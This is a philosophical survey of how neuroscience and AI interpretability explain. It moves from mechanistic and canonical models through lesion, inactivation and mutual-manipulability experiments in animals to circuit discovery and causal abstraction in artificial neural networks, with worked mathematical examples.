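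Gervais agrees with the mechanists that prediction, support for counterfactuals and the ability to unify different cases are not enough for explanation. He argues that dynamical models explain because they provide understanding. He admits that someone may deny that understanding is sufficient for explanation, but says his argument at least shows that the models are more than descriptions. But filler terms can also give people a feeling of understanding, so Gervais needs a test of understanding that doesn't rely on that feeling.

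### Why do different neurons behave alike?

Ross's objection concerns a different kind of question. In 1948 Hodgkin injected current into single nerve cells from crabs and sorted the cells by how they responded. In the cells he called class I, the firing rate starts near zero and rises smoothly as the current increases. In class II cells, firing begins abruptly at a higher rate and then changes little. Class III cells don't keep firing.

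Scientists have since found class I cells in crustaceans and rats, and most cells in the mammalian cortex are of this type. These cells differ greatly in their ion channels. There are more than 100 molecularly distinct potassium channels alone, and a single cell typically has over a dozen types of channel, in varying densities. Neuroscientists wanted to know why such different cells fire in the same pattern.

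Ross thinks that Bard Ermentrout and Nancy Kopell supplied the main part of the answer in 1986. Models of class I cells all go from rest to repeated firing through the same kind of transition, which mathematicians call a saddle-node bifurcation on an invariant circle. Ermentrout and Kopell proved that a continuous change of variables turns any model with this transition into one "canonical" model:

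$$\theta' = (1 - \cos\theta) + (1 + \cos\theta)\,r.$$

Here $\theta$ is a position on a circle, one trip round the circle is one firing, and $r$ represents the input to the cell. When $r$ is negative, $\theta'$ is zero at two points, the resting state and the threshold for firing, so a cell at rest stays there. The two points merge when $r$ reaches zero and disappear when $r$ is positive, so $\theta$ keeps moving round the circle and the cell fires repeatedly.

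We can also work out how often it fires by substituting $x = \tan(\theta/2)$, which turns the equation into $x' = x^2 + r$. On one trip round the circle, $x$ goes from $-\infty$ to $+\infty$. This takes $\pi/\sqrt{r}$, so the firing rate is $\sqrt{r}/\pi$. This rate rises smoothly from zero, as Hodgkin observed.

The canonical model fails the 3M requirement. The variable $\theta$ represents the state of the whole cell, and $r$ represents input from outside it, so neither corresponds to a component. Ross accepts that the equation alone might only describe the cells. In her view, the explanation is the equation together with the proof that models of very different cells all reduce to it. Adding details about the channels in one kind of cell would make this explanation worse, because it would no longer cover the others.

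Ross borrows this view of explanation from the philosopher Robert Batterman, who distinguishes asking why something happens in one case from asking why it happens in many different cases. Physicists answer some questions of the second kind by repeatedly removing details from models of different systems in a way that preserves the behaviour of interest. If the models converge, the removed details make no difference to that behaviour. Batterman calls a simple model in the class of models that converge a minimal model. This adds to the earlier point about multiple realisation by offering a reason why the physical differences don't matter.

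However, the proof assumes that the cells already share the transition. It explains why they then fire in the same pattern, but not why cells with such different channels share the transition. Explaining that requires studying how the currents in each kind of cell interact, and these interactions are features of mechanisms. So the canonical model seems to explain something that no single mechanistic model could, without making mechanistic models unnecessary.

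### Canonical neural computations

Chirimuuta (2014), in *Minimal models and canonical neural computations*, makes a related argument about operations that neuroscientists find throughout the brain. Matteo Carandini and David Heeger call these canonical neural computations. One of them is normalisation, in which a cell's response depends on how strongly the stimulus drives it compared with its neighbours. In a simple form,

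$$R_i = \frac{D_i}{\sigma + \sum_j D_j},$$

where $R_i$ is the cell's response, $D_i$ the drive it receives, $\sigma$ a constant, and the sum covers a pool of cells that includes the cell itself. Suppose $\sigma = 1$, the cell's drive is 10 and the pool's total is 40. The response is $10/41$, or about 0.244. If a brighter light doubles every drive, the response is $20/81$, or about 0.247, so it hardly changes.

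Normalisation occurs in the visual cortex of mammals and in the fruit fly's sense of smell, and different biophysical mechanisms can carry it out. Chirimuuta therefore thinks that examining one of these mechanisms adds little to the explanation. She explains the computation by its efficiency in encoding information. For instance, a cell has a limited range of firing rates, and much of that range would be wasted if the cell encoded overall brightness as well as contrast. She considers this a distinct kind of explanation, closer to explaining a wing by the advantages of flight than to describing its muscles.

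A mechanist can reply that Chirimuuta has changed the question from how the cells normalise to why normalising is useful. This seems correct, and the two questions correspond roughly to Marr's implementational and computational levels. But the second question is still about the brain, and neuroscientists answer it without meeting the 3M requirement. The requirement is therefore too strong as a condition on every explanation in neuroscience. It is much more plausible as a condition on explanations of how a system does something.

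Chirimuuta has since moved further from the mechanists. Her later book, *The Brain Abstracted*, treats rival frameworks in neuroscience as different ways of simplifying the brain, none intrinsically more realistic than the rest, according to the review *Mazviita Chirimuuta, The Brain Abstracted*. In *How do Computational Models in the Cognitive and Brain Sciences Explain?*, Brun compares Chirimuuta's and Ross's accounts with several others and concludes that many, but not all, of these accounts can satisfy the same criteria as causal explanations.

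### How much detail does an explanation need?

Kaplan's claim that more relevant detail makes a better explanation doesn't fit some neuroscience well. Around 1960 Richard FitzHugh reduced the number of variables in the Hodgkin-Huxley model so he could draw the cell's behaviour as a path on a flat diagram. He thought this helped people understand the whole system better than considering all the variables at once. Ross also quotes the mathematicians Frank Hoppensteadt and Eugene Izhikevich, who warn that a model containing every known fact about a cell can become too complicated to analyse and still be far from complete.

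How much detail a model needs depends on what counts as "relevant". In later work, Craver and Kaplan define a complete mechanism as everything that matters to why one thing happens rather than another. If we ask why a cell's firing rate starts near zero rather than jumping, an explanation can leave out any difference between channels that doesn't affect this and still be complete. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026), which applies the 3M requirement to computer simulations of interacting agents, likewise allows modellers to stop well above the level of atoms.

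Arnon Levy and William Bechtel argued in 2013 that omitting details can be the best way to describe a mechanism's organisation. They discuss the feedforward loop, a pattern common in the networks by which genes control each other. In one version, gene X switches on gene Y, and gene Z switches on only when both X and Y are active. Y takes time to build up, so Z switches on only if X stays active long enough. This explains why the system ignores short signals, whichever genes are involved. The explanation still meets the 3M requirement, since X, Y and Z stand for components and the arrows between them stand for causal relations.

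This reply works for explanations that leave out what the parts are made of, but less well for the canonical model, which has no parts.

### Does a mechanistic explanation have to look like one?

Povich thinks people often reject mechanistic accounts because they expect a mechanistic explanation to look like a diagram of a machine. He uses Eric Hochstein's distinction between representing a mechanism and representing it *as* a mechanism. Povich favours the view that an explanation only has to provide information about the mechanism, in any form. *On the role of theory and modeling in neuroscience* (2020) supports him on one point, noting that quantitative mechanistic models often take the form of dynamical systems.

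Carlos Zednik's examples include a simulation by Randall Beer. A simulated creature, controlled by a network of 14 artificial neurons, moves left and right while circles and diamonds fall towards it. It catches the circles and avoids the diamonds, but first it scans each object by moving back and forth. Beer explains the scanning with equations. The creature's speed depends on where the object is in its field of view, and because its network takes time to respond, it keeps overshooting. Zednik argues that these equations describe a mechanism made up of the creature and its surroundings. They are of the same general kind as those in the HKB model, but their variables stand for things that interact to produce the scanning.

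Hochstein worries that if any information about a mechanism is enough, the claim that neuroscience explains mechanistically becomes trivial. Povich replies that it takes work to show *how* a particular model provides the information. But in defending the mechanism sketch argument, he says that constraining a possible mechanism provides information about it. The HKB model also constrains the mechanism, because whatever controls the fingers must have two stable patterns at low speeds and only one at high speeds. By that standard the model is at least partly explanatory, although Povich presents the mechanists' view that it is merely descriptive. To exclude it, he needs a stricter condition on which information counts.

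### Loosening the mapping

Cao and Yamins revised the requirement with artificial neural networks in mind. A network trained to recognise photographs has units that are only loosely like neurons, and it runs on computer chips, so it seems a poor candidate for a mapping onto the brain. Their version, 3M++, has two conditions:

1. The model must be *runnable*. Given new inputs of the kind that the real system receives, it must produce the behaviour that we want to explain.
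2. The mapping from the model to an animal's brain must be of the same kind as the mapping that scientists need between the brains of two animals of the same species.

The second condition, transform similarity, deals with the fact that no two monkeys have the same brain. Scientists who want to compare them usually can't pair off their neurons one by one. Instead, they try to reproduce the response of each neuron in one monkey by adding up the responses of neurons in the same area of the other:

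$$n_i^T(x) = \sum_j a_{ji}\, n_j^S(x),$$

where $n_i^T(x)$ is the response of neuron $i$ in the target monkey to image $x$, $n_j^S(x)$ is the response of neuron $j$ in the source monkey, and the $a_{ji}$ are fixed weights. If this linear mapping is what it takes to compare two monkeys, Cao and Yamins argue, we shouldn't demand a stricter one between a monkey and a model. They don't insist on linear mappings, and say that scientists should use the strictest kind that works between animals.

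Their main example is a deep convolutional network, which analyses an image in a series of layers. When researchers trained such networks to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, the layers came to resemble successive areas of the monkey's visual system. The early layers best predicted responses in V1, the first visual area of the cortex; the middle layers best predicted those in V4; and the late layers best predicted those in the inferior temporal cortex (IT), which helps recognise objects.

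The late layers accounted for about half of the variance in IT responses, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.7. Cao and Yamins cite an unpublished estimate that two monkeys' responses correlate at only about 0.8, and conclude that the network captures about 87 per cent of the variance that any model could be expected to capture. That figure looks too high, because the square of 0.7/0.8 is about 77 per cent. Cao and Yamins acknowledge that the fit is imperfect and that better models will probably need feedback connections.

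### Does the looser requirement exclude anything?

Cao and Yamins say that 3M++ excludes several models that predict well. One is a seven-layer network that other researchers trained to imitate a single cell from the cortex. It reproduces the cell's output accurately, but its layers don't correspond to seven stages inside the cell. Another network predicts how proteins fold, but its layers don't correspond to anything that happens during folding. We can run the HKB model, but it also seems to fail 3M++ because it contains nothing to compare with recordings from a nervous system.

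A network with one enormous layer is a harder case. Mathematicians have proved that such a network can approximate anything a deep network does. Cao and Yamins exclude it because mapping it onto the brain would take a different kind of transform from the one that maps one monkey's brain onto another's. But the proof works by adding up the responses of many units with suitable weights, and the linear mapping does the same. Someone could therefore build a layer wide enough to predict the neurons in V1, V4 and IT equally well. The model would then map onto the brain even though it had none of the brain's successive stages.

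To exclude this network, we also have to test whether we can predict the model's units from the monkey's neurons. Most of the surplus units would presumably have no counterpart in the monkey. Cao and Yamins say that the transform should work both ways, but for convolutional networks they cite results only for the mapping from model to brain.

In *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025), Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, including Cao and Yamins, tested mapping in both directions. Using brain scans of people looking at 1,000 images, they compared ordinary networks with topographic ones, whose training includes a constraint on how the units are laid out in space. Linear mapping from the models to the brain hardly distinguished the two kinds, but linear mapping from the brain to the models separated them clearly and favoured topographic networks with a moderate spatial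 constraint. Requiring both directions can therefore distinguish between models that the one-way test accepts.

They also found that a mapping can be too strict as well as too loose. They trained a population of artificial networks that differed only in their random starting points and the order of their training data, and treated each one as an animal. Matching individual units made the same layer look different across networks, while a very flexible mapping made different layers look too similar. The best method undid the step that turns each unit's total input into an output, applied a linear mapping, and then redid the step. A version of this method also improved predictions between mice, but not noticeably between people, perhaps because brain scans are too coarse.

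3M++ therefore excludes some models, but which ones depends on the transforms the animals need, and nobody has yet established what those are for most of the brain. The requirement has nevertheless spread beyond vision. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) proposes using it to decide whether a language model shows how people actually process language or only how a system possibly could.

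Most of this evidence also consists of responses to images. It supports clause (a) of the original requirement, that a model's variables correspond to parts of the brain, better than clause (b), that its dependencies correspond to causal relations. Two systems that respond alike to many images can still respond differently when someone disables a part of each.

Cao and Yamins require an explanatory model to be intelligible, meaning that a person can reason with it, as well as to meet 3M++. But they doubt that the visual system has an algorithm, as Marr used the term, whose steps make psychological sense. If they are right, a network's units could map onto neurons very well even if no one could say what function most of the units perform.

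## How can one show that a part performs the function assigned to it?

Cao and Yamins map artificial networks onto the visual system because the networks' units respond to images much as neurons do. But a part can respond in the right way and still contribute nothing to the function. For example, the light on a coffee maker comes on whenever the water is heating, but it doesn't heat the water.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes several things that researchers might show about a part of a neural network, whether in a brain or a computer. They might show that the part carries some information, or that the system uses this information. The part is causally relevant if changing it changes the behaviour. Its causal role is the operation it performs, and the organisation of a mechanism is the way its parts' roles depend on each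 other. Researchers often have evidence for one of these claims but make a stronger one.

### Activity that follows a variable

Neuroscientists often record from a neuron while they vary a stimulus, such as the brightness of a picture. If the neuron's firing rate depends strongly on brightness, they say that the neuron is "tuned" to it. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried this and other standard methods on a system that engineers already understood, the MOS 6502 processor. The Apple I used this chip, and an early Atari games console used a nearly identical version. Another team had photographed the chip and worked out how its 3,510 transistors were connected, accurately enough to simulate old video games running on it. Jonas and Kording treated three games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as the chip's behaviours, and counted each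 time a transistor switched on as a spike. The simulation was too slow to play the games for long, so they studied the chip as it started them up.

A few transistors were strongly tuned to the brightness of the most recently displayed pixel. Jonas and Kording plotted five of them, and knew from the chip's design that none was directly involved in setting the brightness. They suspect that the tuning came from differences between stages of the game.

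Their more elaborate analyses had similar problems. When they averaged the activity over small regions of the chip, they found brain-like rhythms that were only by-products of the computation. They also reduced the activity of all the transistors to six components, which they compared with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. One component followed the processor's clock, and another followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Both signals matter to the chip, but finding them gave little idea of how it processes information. They also used Granger causality, which tests whether the past activity of one region helps to predict the activity of another. It correctly indicated that the registers, which hold numbers, affect the accumulator, which holds results, but in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers.

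Brains differ from processors in many ways, as Jonas and Kording admit, so a method that fails on a chip may still work on a brain. But on the chip, the methods gave results much like those that neuroscientists get from brains, and these results did not reveal the functions of the parts. So neuroscientists can't take such results as a sign that they have found functions. The same caution applies to neural correlates of consciousness, the patterns of brain activity that accompany conscious experiences.

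### Information that a system doesn't use

Researchers can also test what information a part's activity carries. In language models, they train a separate program, called a probe, to predict something about a text, such as which words are nouns, from the model's internal activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare this to throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. Someone with good enough equipment might work out the word from the ripples, but that wouldn't mean that the pond represents the word.

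Hu and colleagues cite several studies in which information was present but apparently unused. Researchers can decode an object's category from activity across much of the human visual system, but only some of this activity predicts how people categorise the object. Some language models encode grammatical properties that their training task didn't require. How accurately a probe detects a property is a poor guide to how much that property matters to a model's behaviour.

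Decoding also raises doubts about which parts to study. In the prefrontal cortex, researchers could still decode the details of a task after excluding every neuron that was individually selective for them. A researcher who looked only at single neurons could have missed this information. Hu and colleagues therefore treat the choice of unit, whether a neuron, a circuit or a large population, as a hypothesis to test. To find out whether a system uses the information in any of these units, researchers have to remove or alter that information and see whether later processing changes as they expect.

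### Removing a part

Jonas and Kording disabled the chip's transistors one at a time and checked whether each of three games still started. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The other 385 were necessary for only one or two of the games. Someone who knew nothing about processors might conclude that a transistor necessary only for Donkey Kong, one of the three games, was there specifically to run it.

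It would be a mistake to assign the transistors to particular games, since they belong to circuits that do simple things such as adding binary digits. Presumably some games rely on certain circuits during start-up and others don't. The experiment was cleaner than almost anything possible in a brain, and it showed that the transistors were causally relevant, but it didn't establish their causal roles. Jonas and Kording think they would have learned more if they had made the chip repeat a single operation, such as one sum, instead of running a whole game. They also recall a complaint Yuri Lazebnik made about molecular biology in 2002. He imagined biologists shooting metal particles at identical radios and recording which fault accompanied each damaged component.

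In a living brain, researchers also have trouble removing just the part they want to study. According to *What can we learn from inactivation studies?*, a review of work on the auditory cortex, silencing tissue beyond the edge of a region can exaggerate the region's importance. Sparing some of the region can make it look less important than it is, because what remains may be enough for the task.

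### Does the part belong to the mechanism?

In 2007 Craver proposed a test for whether a part belongs to the mechanism for a phenomenon. His condition, mutual manipulability, combines experiments on the part with experiments on the whole. It is enough that:

1. the part is a part of the system;
2. some change to what the part does changes what the system does;
3. some change to what the system does changes what the part does.

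The roundworm *C. elegans* backs away when someone touches its head. To test whether a touch-sensitive neuron helps cause this response, experimenters can disable the neuron and see whether the worm still reverses, stimulate the neuron without touching the worm, or record from the neuron while touching the worm. The coffee maker's light fails the first test because breaking it doesn't affect the coffee.

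The condition covers only whether a part belongs to a mechanism, which is less than showing what the part's function is. A transistor in one of the chip's adding circuits could satisfy all three clauses for Donkey Kong, since removing it stops the game and starting the game changes how it switches. The transistor does belong to the mechanism that runs the game, but its function is still to help add binary digits.

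Craver explained "change" using Woodward's idea of an ideal intervention. An ideal intervention on one variable affects a second variable only by way of the first. Let $\psi$ be the worm's whole response, from touch to reversal, let $\phi$ be the neuron's firing, and let $I$ be the experimenter's intervention on $\psi$. In 2016 Baumgartner and Gebharter, in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, argued that no intervention on $\psi$ could be ideal in this sense. They considered three ways in which it might work:

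- $I \to \psi \to \phi$, where the worm's response causes the neuron to fire;
- $I \to \phi \to \psi$, where the neuron's firing causes the response;
- $\phi \leftarrow I \to \psi$, where the intervention causes the response and the firing separately.

The firing is part of the response, so if either caused the other, something would help to cause itself. Most mechanists accept that wholes and their parts can't cause one another. But if $I$ causes both separately, it is "fat-handed", like a pianist who hits two keys while aiming for one. $I$ then reaches the neuron by a route that bypasses $\psi$, so it isn't an ideal intervention. The difficulty is general, because a system's behaviour can't change unless something changes among its parts. Baumgartner and Gebharter conclude that Craver's condition, understood in Woodward's original terms, implies either that mechanisms have no components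 or that being a component is a kind of causing.

Baumgartner and Gebharter keep the experiments and make use of their fat-handedness. If experimenters can't find a way to change the whole without also changing some of its parts, the best explanation may be that those parts make up the phenomenon. On this view, the experiments provide indirect evidence that the parts belong to it.

### Between the touch and the reversal

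Craver, Glennan and Povich, in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, a paper from 2021, reply that an experimenter who touches a worm doesn't intervene on the whole response at all. The touch is the input, $\psi_{\text{in}}$, and the backward movement is the output, $\psi_{\text{out}}$. A component is something that lies causally between them, an idea that Harinen had developed in *Mutual manipulability and causal inbetweenness* (2018). In the revised account, researchers can establish that a neuron is a component by showing that:

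- if they provide the input but prevent the neuron from firing, the output changes or doesn't occur;
- if they make the neuron fire, the output occurs;
- when the input leads to the output, the neuron fires;
- the firing is of the same kind, and in an overlapping range, in all these experiments.

The last requirement, matching, is new. Brushing a worm's head with a hair makes the neuron fire faster, and an experimenter can kill the neuron by overstimulating it. But brushing the worm's head can't kill the neuron, so the link between extreme firing and cell death isn't part of how the worm responds to touch. Craver and colleagues admit that they can't yet define "the same kind" of activity in general.

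They also say that a component can fail these tests. The bottom bracket of a bicycle holds the spindle that the pedals turn. Nobody could pedal the bicycle without it, but nobody can make the bicycle move by stimulating the bracket. If a surgeon removes one of a person's kidneys, the other usually keeps the concentration of the blood normal, so the experiment makes the missing kidney look irrelevant.

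Baumgartner and Casini (2025) reply in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation* that the revised account gives up what made the original interesting. The touch causes the firing and the firing causes the reversal, so a "constitutive" explanation is now just a causal explanation with intermediate steps. *Rethinking interlevel experiments* makes the same complaint. Baumgartner and Casini add that touching a worm doesn't change the phenomenon, which is the way the worm responds to touch. Changing that would require something like rewiring its nervous system.

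This objection matters to philosophers who think constitutive explanation is a separate kind of explanation. It matters less to a biologist who wants to know whether a neuron helps turn a touch into a movement, because the experiments can still show whether it does.

Baumgartner and Casini's other objection matters more in practice. Since a component can fail the new tests, failing them doesn't show that something *isn't* a component. Craver had used his original condition to exclude things from mechanisms. He argued, for example, that the changes in the brain's blood flow when people perform mental tasks are not part of the mechanism by which they perform them. Researchers who want to exclude a neuron can't rely on the fact that the animal manages without it, and need some other reason to think that it has no role.

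### Parts that cover for each other

Components of an artificial network can compensate for the loss of another, much as one kidney can for the other. Language models have components called attention heads, which move information from one position in a text to another. Researchers often ablate a head, which means removing or overwriting its contribution, and measure how much worse the model becomes at predicting the next word. According to Hu and colleagues, Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda found in 2024 that later components partly compensate for the missing head, by an amount that varies from one input to another.

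Suppose an attention head normally adds 3 points to the score of the correct word. If someone removes it and later components then add 2 points more than usual, the score falls by only 1. An experimenter who looked only at the final score would conclude that the head contributed 1 point instead of 3. This can happen without further training, because removing the head changes the later components' inputs and therefore their outputs.

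Animals can show the same pattern over longer periods. Two regions of the primate brain, the frontal eye field and the superior colliculus, can each trigger rapid eye movements. *Methods matter*, a guide to techniques for interfering with the brain, reports that permanent damage to either region impairs these movements only briefly, whereas damage to both has lasting effects. Experimenters who damaged one region and tested the animal much later might conclude that the region played no role in eye movements.

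### When silencing a part disrupts another

Removing a part can also make it look more important than it is. *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (Otchy, Wolff and colleagues, 2015) studied Nif, a small region of the zebra finch's brain. Nif sends signals to HVC, a region that neuroscientists believe generates the timing of the bird's song.

In five birds, Otchy and colleagues injected Nif on both sides of the brain with a drug that silences neurons. The birds usually sang within 20 minutes, but their songs sounded like the babbling of young birds that have not yet learned to sing. The same dose had no effect when injected slightly above Nif and closer to HVC, so the drug had probably not leaked into HVC. In five other birds, they destroyed Nif permanently. These birds started singing again two days later, and their songs were much the same as before.

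They found the same discrepancy in rats that had learned to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Silencing a small part of the motor cortex severely disrupted the skill in five rats. The experimenters later destroyed the motor cortex of one of these rats, and ten days afterwards the rat performed as well as before.

The animals had no chance to relearn their skills through practice before the test. To find out what happened in the meantime, Otchy and colleagues destroyed Nif on one side of the brain while recording from HVC. They destroyed more than 80 per cent of it in four of 11 birds. Activity in HVC dropped at once, and some of the songs the birds sang in the next few hours were badly degraded. By the second day the songs were back to normal, and by the third HVC's activity during singing had almost completely recovered. HVC's activity initially changed more in birds that had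 lost more of Nif.

Silencing Nif therefore showed that it was causally relevant to the song, but not what it contributed. Nif might supply some of the song's pattern, or it might just keep HVC active enough for HVC to produce the pattern. The song returned in its old form without practice, which would not be expected if Nif supplied the pattern. Otchy and colleagues call a region "instructive" if it provides information or computation that the system can't get elsewhere, and "permissive" if the behaviour needs the region's activity but not its information. They think that Nif is permissive for adult song, though it may be instructive when young birds learn to sing.

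Otchy and colleagues also simulated HVC as a chain of neurons in which each group sets off the next. When they removed the input from Nif, activity moved along the chain more slowly and often stopped before the end. It recovered as the simulated neurons became easier to trigger. After damage to Nif, the real birds' songs also slowed and broke off early, then recovered. This similarity is better evidence about Nif's role than a spoiled song alone, because it concerns how the song went wrong. But Otchy and colleagues acknowledge that other mechanisms might explain the recovery.

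Recovery alone doesn't show that a part was merely permissive. In *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics*, researchers permanently silenced many of the inhibitory neurons in HVC itself. The birds' songs deteriorated for 30 to 90 days and then became very similar to the originals, although some of HVC's activity was still abnormal. The brain may have found another way to produce the song in that time. The evidence that Nif is merely permissive is stronger because the birds in that experiment recovered quickly and without practice.

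The effect of silencing a part can also depend on the method. In *Holistic Motor Control of Zebra Finch Song Syllable Sequences*, researchers used light to disturb Nif's connections to HVC for 200 milliseconds at a time while four birds sang, and found no measurable change in the song. This fits the idea that Nif provides general support, since HVC might easily keep working through a short interruption. But the disturbance may have been too weak to be informative.

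### Predicting the pattern of changes

Hu and colleagues recommend that, before intervening, researchers state the operation they think a part performs and predict from it where and when effects will appear, which quantities will change and in which direction, and which will stay about the same. Checking whether there is coffee in the jug isn't enough to show what the coffee maker's valve does, because removing the valve could spoil the coffee whether its job was to stop the backflow or to control the temperature.

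Researchers can make more exact predictions of this kind about artificial networks. In an interchange intervention, for instance, they replace an internal value with the value it has when the network receives a different input, then check whether the output changes as it would if the network followed the proposed algorithm.

Hu and colleagues note that a component's apparent importance can change with how researchers corrupt the input and which score they use. A role that shows up under only one procedure may be partly a product of that procedure.

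### How the roles fit together

Even when researchers know what several parts do, they may not know how the parts depend on each other. Hu and colleagues illustrate this with a 2016 study by Nuo Li and others. Mice had to wait before making a movement. During the delay, neural activity in part of the motor cortex on both sides of the brain predicted which movement was coming. Each side might have maintained this activity on its own, the two sides might have kept copies of the same information, or each might have needed the other.

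Li and colleagues briefly silenced one side. When they stopped, its activity quickly returned to the pattern that predicted the movement. If the two sides had been completely independent, the silenced side could not have recovered the lost information. When they silenced both sides, the pattern had not returned by the end of the delay, which suggests that the side they left alone had restored the other in the first experiment. After they cut the fibres connecting the two sides, each could still maintain the activity by itself. The two sides are partly redundant modules, and the connection between them lets one correct the other.

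By comparing the results of the two kinds of silencing, Li and colleagues learned something about how the mechanism is organised, which most experiments on single parts cannot show. Silencing one side might, on its own, have suggested that the region hardly mattered to the plan, and silencing both would have shown that it mattered but not how the sides were related.

The mechanism extends beyond the two sides of the cortex, however. *Cerebellar Contribution to Preparatory Activity in Motor Neocortex* reports that disrupting signals from the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain, also disturbs the activity in this region. The activity recovered quickly afterwards, even when the researchers disrupted both sides of the cerebellum. They suggest that other regions may maintain the relevant information during the disruption.

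A system's organisation can also be more stable than its parts. Hu and colleagues cite studies of language models in which a circuit's algorithm stayed much the same during training and across model sizes, while the components that carried it out changed. A mapping onto particular attention heads may then be correct for one model at one point in training and wrong soon afterwards. Hu and colleagues therefore suggest that researchers revisit their original choice of parts once they know how the roles fit together, and ask whether a more abstract description would hold in more cases.

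## How are algorithms mapped onto neural networks, and is the mapping unique?

Researchers can record every value inside an artificial neural network, change any of them and rerun the network as often as they like, which they can't do with a brain. So if several mappings fit the same artificial network equally well, the reason isn't limited access to its internals.

A neural network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by fixed weights, adds them up, and usually applies a further step, such as ReLU, which replaces negative totals with zero. An explanation of how the network does something needs an algorithm and an account of where in the network each step happens. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two strategies for finding such explanations. Researchers can look for the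 relevant part of the network first and then work out what it computes, or propose an algorithm first and then search the network for it.

### Starting with a circuit

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers think produces one behaviour. For example, language models can usually complete "After Anna and Tom had lunch, Tom handed the bill to" with "Anna". In 2023 Kevin Wang and colleagues traced this ability in GPT-2 Small, an early model from OpenAI, to several groups of attention heads. They concluded that some heads signal the position of the repeated name, and later heads use this signal to attend to the other name and copy it.

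To find a circuit, researchers usually patch connections, replacing the values that pass along them with values from a different input, and keep the connections that matter to the output. One automated method works backwards from the output and discards every connection whose effect is below a threshold. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes faster methods that estimate all the effects at once, and says that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in a behaviour.

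Some researchers now begin by building a more readable copy of the network, replacing some of its layers with combinations of features that people can label. They then graph how the features affect each other on a particular prompt. In one test on an 18-layer model, the copy's top prediction for the next word matched the original's on only about half of the prompts. Researchers can make the copy match exactly on a given prompt by adding corrections and holding the attention patterns fixed, but the graph then leaves part of the computation unexplained.

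Searching for circuits piece by piece can also fail in a more basic way. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives an example that we can check by hand. A network receives a number $x$ between 0 and 1. Each of its three hidden units holds a copy of $x$, and the output unit adds the first copy, subtracts the second and adds the third:

$$y = x - x + x = x.$$

The first and third units each give the right output on their own, so each is a perfect circuit. They are the same size, so we can't choose between them by preferring smaller circuits. A search that tries removing one unit at a time finds neither. Removing only the first or only the third unit makes the output 0, and removing only the second makes it $2x$, so the search keeps all three.

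### Starting with an algorithm

Psychologists sometimes show people or animals two pairs of objects and ask whether the relation within one pair is the same as the relation within the other. If both pairs match, or neither does, the answer is yes. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, consider an obvious algorithm for this task. Let $A_1$ to $A_4$ be the four objects, each coded as 0 or 1, and let square brackets stand for 1 if the statement inside them is true and 0 if it is false. Then

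$$B_1 = [A_1 = A_2], \qquad B_2 = [A_3 = A_4], \qquad C = [B_1 = B_2].$$

They also describe a small network that does the task. Its first hidden layer has four units, which compute

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2,\; x_2 - x_1,\; x_3 - x_4,\; x_4 - x_3).$$

The second hidden layer computes

$$g = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4,\; h_3 + h_4 - h_1 - h_2,\; h_1 + h_2,\; h_3 + h_4),$$

and the output is

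$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(g_1 + g_2 - 0.99\,g_3 - 0.99\,g_4).$$

The network answers yes when $y = 0$ and no when $y$ is positive.

Geiger and colleagues map $B_1$ onto the units $h_1$ and $h_2$ together. $B_1$ is 1 when these two units have the same value and 0 otherwise. They map $B_2$ onto $h_3$ and $h_4$ in the same way, and $C$ onto the output. The second hidden layer corresponds to nothing in the algorithm.

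The network and the algorithm give the same answers, but they might do so for different reasons. We can check with an interchange intervention, swapping values from one input (the source) into a run on another (the base), in both the network and the algorithm. Here the base is $(1,1,1,0)$, the source is $(0,1,1,1)$, and we replace $h_1$ and $h_2$:

| Run | $h$ | $g$ | $y$ | Network's answer | Algorithm ($B_1$, $B_2$, $C$) |
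|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0.01 | no | 1, 0, 0 |
| Source | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.01 | no | 0, 1, 0 |
| Base with $h_1$, $h_2$ from source | (0, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | yes | 0, 0, 1 |

The network outputs no for both inputs, but yes when the two runs are mixed. The algorithm also outputs yes, because setting $B_1$ to 0 in the base makes both pairs count as different. Mapping $B_1$ onto $h_1$ alone would fail the test, because $h_1$ is 0 in both runs and replacing it would leave the network's output at no.

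### Causal abstraction

Geiger and colleagues state the general condition as

$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(L_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(H_{\omega(i)}).$$

$L$ is the detailed causal model (the network) and $H$ is the simpler one (the algorithm). $L_i$ is the network after an intervention $i$, and "Run" gives the values of all the variables when the computation finishes. The map $\tau$ translates the network's values into the algorithm's, and $\omega$ translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. In words, we must get the same result whether we intervene on the network and then translate the resulting values, or translate the intervention and then apply it to the algorithm.

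In the last row of the table, $i$ sets $h_1$ to 0 and $h_2$ to 1, and $\omega(i)$ sets $B_1$ to 0. Both sides of the equation then give $B_1 = 0$, $B_2 = 0$ and $C = 1$. If the equation holds for every intervention that $\omega$ covers, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. This makes clause (b) of Kaplan and Craver's 3M requirement more exact by specifying which experiments must come out the same if the algorithm's dependencies correspond to causal relations in the network.

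A large network allows too many interventions to test them all, and real networks seldom match an algorithm perfectly. Researchers therefore sample pairs of inputs and report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of interchange interventions after which the network gives the output the algorithm predicts. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) points out that IIA compares only outputs. The equation above is stricter because it also covers the intermediate variables.

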